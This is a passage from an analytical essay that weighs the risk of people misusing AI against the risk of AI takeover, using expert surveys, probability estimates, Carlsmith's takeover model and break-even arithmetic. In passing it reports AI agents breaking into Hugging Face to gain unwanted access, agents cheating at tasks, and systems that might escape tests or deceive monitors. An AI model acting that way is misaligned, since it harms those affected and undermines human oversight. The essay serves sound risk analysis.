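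Bales thinks that a weakened society could end in catastrophe in three ways. A small group could gain extreme and lasting power. People could hand most decisions to AI systems that compete for narrow interests or pursue crude targets such as economic output. Or AI could still seize power, which would be easier in such a society because AI systems would already hold more power and people would be less able to organise against them. Someone who doubts that AI could defeat a healthy society therefore has less reason to doubt that it could defeat a badly weakened one.

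The model's weakness is that harms can also reduce one another. Bales acknowledges this, giving the example of a dramatic accident that leads to careful regulation, and he accepts that AI might make governments more capable. He sets these possibilities aside to examine how things could go badly wrong. That is a sensible way to look for dangers, but it doesn't indicate how likely they are.

Some of the interaction in 2026 was of the helpful kind, in which one harm made at least some later harms less likely. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI tightened its monitoring and the heads of rival companies called for outside evaluators. Showing which kind of interaction is more common would take many more such cases.

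### How much of the dispute is left

Removing the mixed cases would distort the comparison between the two threats. Suppose AI contributes to 100 deaths, of which 60 are purely human-directed, 5 are purely autonomy harm, and 35 needed both. Without the mixed cases, human-directed harm is twelve times as large as autonomy harm. But better human intentions would have prevented 95 deaths and better AI obedience 40, so the first remedy would have prevented only a little more than twice as many deaths as the second.

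Removing the mixed cases is particularly unfair to people who worry about autonomy. Everyday cheating by AI agents can happen even when everyone means well, but it seldom does much damage. In the most serious case so far, the break-in at Hugging Face, the developer had neglected a precaution. If every case involving human carelessness is excluded, harm from AI autonomy will look rare for as long as developers are careless.

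It is not worth arguing further over whether such a case was really misuse or rogue AI, since either remedy would have worked. Gradual disempowerment and high prices set by obedient software also give neither side much support, because they can happen without either AI that has its own aims or people who intend harm.

The remaining disagreement is about two predictions. The first is that systems much more capable than today's would escape the control of even careful, well-meaning developers. The second is that people who controlled such systems would use them to dominate everyone else. A person can believe both, and because of the alignment dilemma, progress against the first danger may increase the second.

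## Estimating which threat is larger

Nobody can observe the chance of an AI takeover or an AI-assisted dictatorship. Estimates come from individual experts, surveys, step-by-step arguments and simple arithmetic, all of which can mislead.

### What prominent people expect, and by when

Bill Gates thinks people are the more urgent danger. In October 2026 he told CNN to expect "a lot of negative surprises" over the next year from criminals using the latest models without safeguards. He mainly expects cyberattacks, because extortion is already an established business. He said loss of control is "years away in terms of the big impact", according to International Business Times' *Gates Warns That AI Cyberattacks Will Bring "a Lot of Negative Surprises"*.

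Gates does not dismiss the danger of AI autonomy. Exame's *Nem robôs, nem apocalipse* (2026), a Brazilian report, notes that he had written in August that more powerful models might start to act against people's interests. His ranking of the two threats covers only the next year or so.

Sam Altman of OpenAI warned the UN Security Council of both dangers in September. He said that AI might advance faster than people can monitor it, and that a single company, individual or country might use it to impose its interests on everyone else. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has a shorter timetable than Gates. Rai reports in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman* that Hassabis called this year's incidents with AI agents early warnings and said major incidents could come as soon as 2027 if security does not improve.

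Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*. He also called the risk from existing models low, so he and Gates may not disagree much about 2026. Hubinger worries about later systems because nobody yet has a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Insiders call such a number p(doom), short for the probability of doom. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. The periods and conditions vary too. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, collects two high estimates, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives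 one from Dario Amodei:

| Who | Chance | Of what | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | About 50% | Human extinction | No period given |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Human extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
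| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | Catastrophe, including intentional misuse | No period given |

Averaging these figures would make no sense, because Amodei's combines the two threats we want to compare and Williams's applies only if nobody does anything to slow AI down. We can learn from them that some well-informed people are very worried, but not which threat is larger.

### What the newest forecasts found

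Surveys at least put the same question to everyone. For Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have strong records of predicting events, answered questions between May 19 and June 10, 2026. One question concerned a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities:

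| By the end of | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030. The risk is therefore higher in the rapid scenario, about five times as high over the longer periods and about twelve times as high by 2030.

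These odds do not separate misuse from autonomy, but some of the other answers are more informative. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. AI pursuing its own ends was not among the leading causes they named, although agents like the ones that broke into Hugging Face could carry out some of those cyberattacks.

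Experts also gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of today's eight largest democratic economies will become authoritarian by 2040. That is five times the chance they gave to a mass-death catastrophe by 2050, which suggests that they regard serious political harm as much more likely than mass death. This does not make misuse five times worse, because part of the 25% reflects causes other than AI, and voters or protesters can sometimes restore a democracy.

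The survey closed a month before the Hugging Face break-in, so the answers might be different today. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, which covers a survey of national security specialists by the Institute for Security and Technology, has the same problem, because the specialists answered before the loss-of-control incidents. Many of them said they had already had to revise their predictions in the months before the survey.

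### The survey that separates the two threats

The best direct comparison, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), is a little older. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. 214 experts completed all three rounds.

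The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would lead to catastrophe by 2030. Catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and human rights. These are the results for the four risks that matter most here:

| Risk | Experts claiming expertise | Chance if current practices continue | Chance with cost-effective precautions |
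|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 80 | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 125 | About 17% | 9% |

On these figures, the risk from deliberate attacks is only about four percentage points higher than the risk from AI's own goals. The 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks, about 15% to 27.5%, includes the 17% estimate for AI's own goals, and different groups of experts rated the two risks.

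The top row could also support either side, because Saeri and colleagues defined dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, to include harm from malicious people, misaligned AI and plain failures. We can't add the rows together, because one event could belong in several.

The experts rated only subjects they said they knew, and specialists may worry most about their own subject. One question avoided this problem by asking every expert to choose three top concerns from the whole list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by concentration of power (23.5%) and deliberate disinformation and surveillance (22.1%). AI pursuing its own goals was not in the top five. The survey results therefore lean towards the cynical view for the years to 2030.

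But it is a poor measure of expected harm, because a cyberattack that costs $101 billion and an event that kills everyone both count as one catastrophe. An expert could answer, without contradiction, that misuse is more likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030 and that autonomy is more likely to cause extinction.

### How far to trust the surveys

People who agree to answer questions about AI risk may be more worried about it than people who don't. Of the 826 invitations Saeri and colleagues could track, 163 led to a completed survey, and other experts nominated themselves. The researchers acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than forecasters with proven records do. In earlier forecasting tournaments, estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, but an event had to kill about 800 million people to count.

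Survey answers from the audience at a Harvard event show how large the effect of self-selection might be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before the event, the audience's average estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 50.5%. AI researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%. Self-selection explains only part of the gap, because the Harvard question added a condition and had people choose a range instead of writing in a number, and AI had improved in the meantime.

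Misreading a survey question can distort an estimate as much as a biased sample can. In an earlier round of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, experts predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly, and the average answer was 23%. The institute's report first presented this as the probability of rapid progress, and the institute corrected it after a reader objected, according to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*.

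*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) did ask for the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe, but it surveyed AI models. It put the 2023 question to 241 models from 33 developers, and almost all named loss of control. Their answers are not expert evidence, and they are worth far less than 241 independent opinions because the models learned from much the same writing about AI, in which takeover is a common subject.

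### Multiplying the steps to a takeover

Another approach is to break the argument into steps and estimate the probability of each. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) does this for a takeover by 2070. Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying them gives the probability of the whole sequence.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running total |
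|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
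| This grows until people have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called the result of about 5% "highly-unstable". In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

Companies now sell agents that plan over many steps and outperform experts in some fields, and they have strong incentives to keep improving them. If we treat the first two steps as certain and leave the other four probabilities unchanged, the total doubles to about 10%. The later probabilities might also need to change, because if powerful AI arrives in the 2020s rather than the 2060s, researchers have less time to solve alignment but also have real systems to study.

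The main worry about this method is that a long list of steps can make almost anything look unlikely. People may set each probability a little too low and forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened. Carlsmith added an appendix to guard against such errors. The opposite worry is that a vivid list can make a story more convincing than it should be. There is also much less evidence for the later steps. The Hugging Face break-in shows AI agents seeking access nobody wanted them to have, but it caused far less than $1 trillion in damage.

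Carlsmith's method is most useful for locating a disagreement. Two people whose overall estimates are 1% and 20% can compare their six numbers to see whether they disagree about how hard alignment is or about whether people would notice a problem in time.

### Rating the ways people could misuse AI

Carlsmith left misuse out, so his total cannot settle the comparison by itself. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, did the opposite. The report, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, covers existential catastrophes that result from human decisions and leaves out takeovers by misaligned AI. Martin gave these overall ratings:

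| Scenario | How plausible | How severe | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | Moderate | High | AI speeds up weapons research and makes rival states fear that the loser will lose everything |
| Lasting totalitarianism | Low | Moderate to high | A regime uses surveillance and AI weapons to rule the world without possible resistance |
| Decay | High | Moderate to low | Unemployment, disinformation and cheap weapons gradually make society fragile |

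Martin considered war the biggest threat, because wars have often put new technology to destructive use and several routes to an AI-driven war are already easy to describe. Among near-term threats, the report singles out cyberattacks and biological weapons, which depend heavily on software and knowledge and can spread to many users.

Much of "decay" would count as structural harm here, since it can happen when everyone means well. The ratings also come from what Martin calls "initial intuition and judgement", on scales from 1 to 10. Such scores help researchers choose what to study first, but researchers can't multiply them as Carlsmith multiplied his probabilities, because a likelihood score of 8 doesn't necessarily mean twice the probability of a 4. An 8 might mean 40% and a 4 might mean 1%.

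It would be fairer to treat misuse the way Carlsmith treated takeover. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that AI becomes able to replace most soldiers and officials, a 30% chance that some leader then uses it to seize total power, a 30% chance that nobody stops the attempt, and a 40% chance that the resulting regime lasts indefinitely. Multiplying these gives 1.8%. Critics could dispute every number, but they could at least dispute each one separately.

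Martin started from a 2019 survey in which researchers divided the probability of an AI catastrophe among several scenarios. Going by the medians, the researchers assigned about 40% to war, misuse and "other", and the rest to various ways of losing control to AI. But their median confidence in their own answers was 2 out of 7, and the survey predates every AI system that people now worry about. It is useful mainly as evidence that even specialists who took AI takeover seriously saw other dangers too.

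### Why informed people disagree

If the two sides disagreed only because they valued different things, more evidence would not help them agree. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) tested whether this was so, using interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many leading AI researchers and executives. A group of language models extracted 1,943 conclusions and the premises behind them, then sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values.

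Of these conclusions, 209 concerned existential risk (106 pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral). The researchers paired each pessimistic conclusion with each optimistic one by a different speaker, and found that the two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs. The speakers mostly disagreed about what causes what and about what will happen. Arguments about AI companions depended much more on values and definitions, such as whether friendship with a machine counts as friendship.

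Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, illustrate the pattern. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do now. LeCun expects countermeasures to follow each breakthrough, and breakthroughs to spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy replies that there is no second chance after an existential mistake, and that keeping a self-modifying system safe forever would be like writing the most complex software ever without a bug.

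LeCun's point about breakthroughs is relevant to both threats. If every new ability spreads quickly, a would-be dictator and a rogue AI system will both face opponents with similar tools. If one company or one system can get far ahead, both threats become more dangerous. So a person who changes their forecast of how quickly abilities will spread should probably revise both estimates in the same direction.

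The study is limited to a single podcast with a technical audience, and it compares optimists with pessimists, not people who fear misuse with people who fear autonomous AI. The result also depends on the models' guesses about what speakers left unsaid. About three quarters of the arguments had at least one unstated premise, and speakers left values unstated more often than anything else (42.5% of the time). Two people checked the models' work for thirty speakers, which helps, but the models could easily have missed some unstated values.

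Still, the finding is plausible, since hardly anybody in this dispute wants a takeover or a dictatorship. It means evidence could narrow the disagreement, though it may not. Koçak and colleagues mention an earlier project in which experts with opposing views on AI risk worked together for months but moved very little towards agreement.

### A break-even calculation

A reader who distrusts all these estimates can instead ask how likely a takeover would have to be to matter more than misuse. The numbers below are illustrative.

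Suppose that people using AI kill a million others every year for ten years, which is roughly the number who die on the world's roads. That makes ten million deaths. Now suppose that there is some chance, p, that AI pursuing its own ends kills all eight billion people during the same decade. The expected deaths are equal when

p × 8,000,000,000 = 10,000,000,

so p is 0.125%, or 1 in 800.

A million deaths a year is a generous figure for misuse, because nothing in the public record suggests that AI killed people on that scale in 2026. Even so, someone who ranks misuse higher on this basis has to believe that the chance of AI exterminating humanity within ten years is below 0.125%. Hubinger's estimate of 10% is 80 times that threshold, and even a tenth of his estimate would be eight times the threshold.

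The result depends on the period considered. Over a single year, a million deaths equal a 1-in-8,000 chance of extinction in expected deaths. Gates could reasonably think the chance for the coming year is lower than that, since today's AI depends on data centres that people can switch off. He could therefore be right about 2027, and Hubinger about the years to 2036.

Hardly anybody can tell a 1-in-800 chance from a 1-in-8,000 chance by intuition, and people who can't should not be confident in a ranking that depends on the difference. The calculation also assumes that a takeover kills everybody. If half of takeovers instead left people alive but powerless, the break-even point would double to 0.25%.

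### Adding a catastrophe that people cause

So far the comparison has left out catastrophes that people cause, which is unfair to the cynical view. Gates told NBC in September that AI is powerful enough to "drive events that cause a billion deaths", according to International Business Times' *Bill Gates Calls AI Self-Regulation 'Insane'*. He thinks small groups with the latest tools can now design new pathogens, which once took the resources of a state.

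Specialists partly support Gates's claim. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The experts predicted that this risk would rise substantially if language models reached certain levels of performance. But the study doesn't support the scale of Gates's claim, because a billion deaths is ten thousand times as many as 100,000.

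The next table keeps the ten million deaths from ordinary misuse and adds some chance of a billion-death attack during the decade. The last column shows how likely extinction by autonomous AI would have to be to match the total.

| Chance of a billion-death attack | Expected deaths from all misuse | Break-even chance of extinction by AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 million | 0.125% |
| 1% | 20 million | 0.25% |
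| 5% | 60 million | 0.75% |
| 10% | 110 million | 1.375% |

This matters a great deal to someone who puts the chance of extinction by AI near 1%, because their ranking depends on whether an attack is closer to 5% or 10% likely. Anyone who accepts Hubinger's figure would have to put the chance of a billion-death attack within ten years at 79% to rank misuse higher, so the difference matters much less to them.

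The ranking becomes uncertain even for them if misuse could also kill everyone, as a war fought with AI-designed weapons might. Both threats would then involve the same number of deaths, so only their probabilities would matter. If a careful person can only place each probability between 0.1% and 10%, either threat could be a hundred times as likely as the other.

Extinction is hard to bring about by either route. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that extinction needs a separate explanation from other catastrophes, because people live far apart in very different conditions and some could adapt even to a global disaster. Evidence that AI can do terrible damage is therefore not evidence that it can kill the last survivors. Carlsmith offers a reason to think autonomous AI would be better at killing them than most disasters. A power-seeking system would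 work against anyone who tried to contain it, while radioactive contamination does not actively spread itself or resist cleanup. A pandemic is more like contamination in this respect. Armies do resist, but soldiers usually want some of their own side to survive.

Counting deaths also leaves out the harm of a permanent dictatorship that keeps most of its subjects alive. Someone who considers such a dictatorship almost as bad as extinction should give more weight to misuse than someone who thinks even the worst regimes eventually fall, and evidence about AI can't settle their disagreement.

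### What the ranking would change

Several important measures address both threats, so we don't need to know which is larger to judge them useful. An outside auditor can test whether a model will help a terrorist and whether it tries to escape its test environment. Elon Musk proposed in September that the major developers test one another's models for both weapons development and deliberate deception. Better security also helps with both threats, because many of the barriers that stop a thief from copying a model make it harder for the model to copy itself.

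Gates makes the same argument about monitoring. He says the records that would reveal a criminal using AI would also help show whether the AI was acting on its own. This is right for criminals and today's agents, but monitoring works less well against a government that exempts itself or a future system clever enough to deceive whoever reads the records.

Knowing which threat is larger is a poor guide to spending, even on measures that help against only one of them. A large danger that nobody knows how to reduce may deserve less money than a smaller one with a cheap remedy. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues questioned expected sensible precautions to cut the chance of catastrophe by about 9 percentage points for weapons and cyberattacks and 8 points for AI pursuing its own goals. The researchers warn that the size of these reductions may partly reflect how high each initial estimate was.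 Still, these figures would not justify spending nearly everything on one threat.

The ranking matters most for measures that reduce one threat but increase the other. Suppose governments merged the leading AI companies into a single project. This would end the race between the companies, but it would also remove the protection that competing suppliers give against a coup. If the merger halved the risk of an AI takeover and doubled the risk of people seizing power, it would reduce the total risk only if a takeover had been more than twice as likely as a seizure of power by people. For example, the total would fall from 8% to 7% if the initial risks were 6% for an AI takeover and 2% for a seizure by people, but it would rise from 4% to 5% if both were 2%.

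Surveillance poses a similar problem, though both dangers are forms of misuse. Martin points out that close monitoring may be necessary to stop a small group from building a biological weapon, but could gradually become a tool of totalitarian rule.

Open model weights, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest case because they spread power but also make misuse easier. Gates warns that users can remove the built-in monitoring, and a developer who finds that a published model is dangerous can't take it back. Gates thinks such models could stay free and customisable under a general layer of safeguards, though it is hard to see how those safeguards would apply to somebody running one at home.

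Even if people are the greater threat, whether to publish the most capable models depends on which people are most dangerous. Someone who mainly fears terrorists and extortionists has good reason to oppose publication, while someone who mainly fears a president or a company with a monopoly on powerful AI has good reason to support it.
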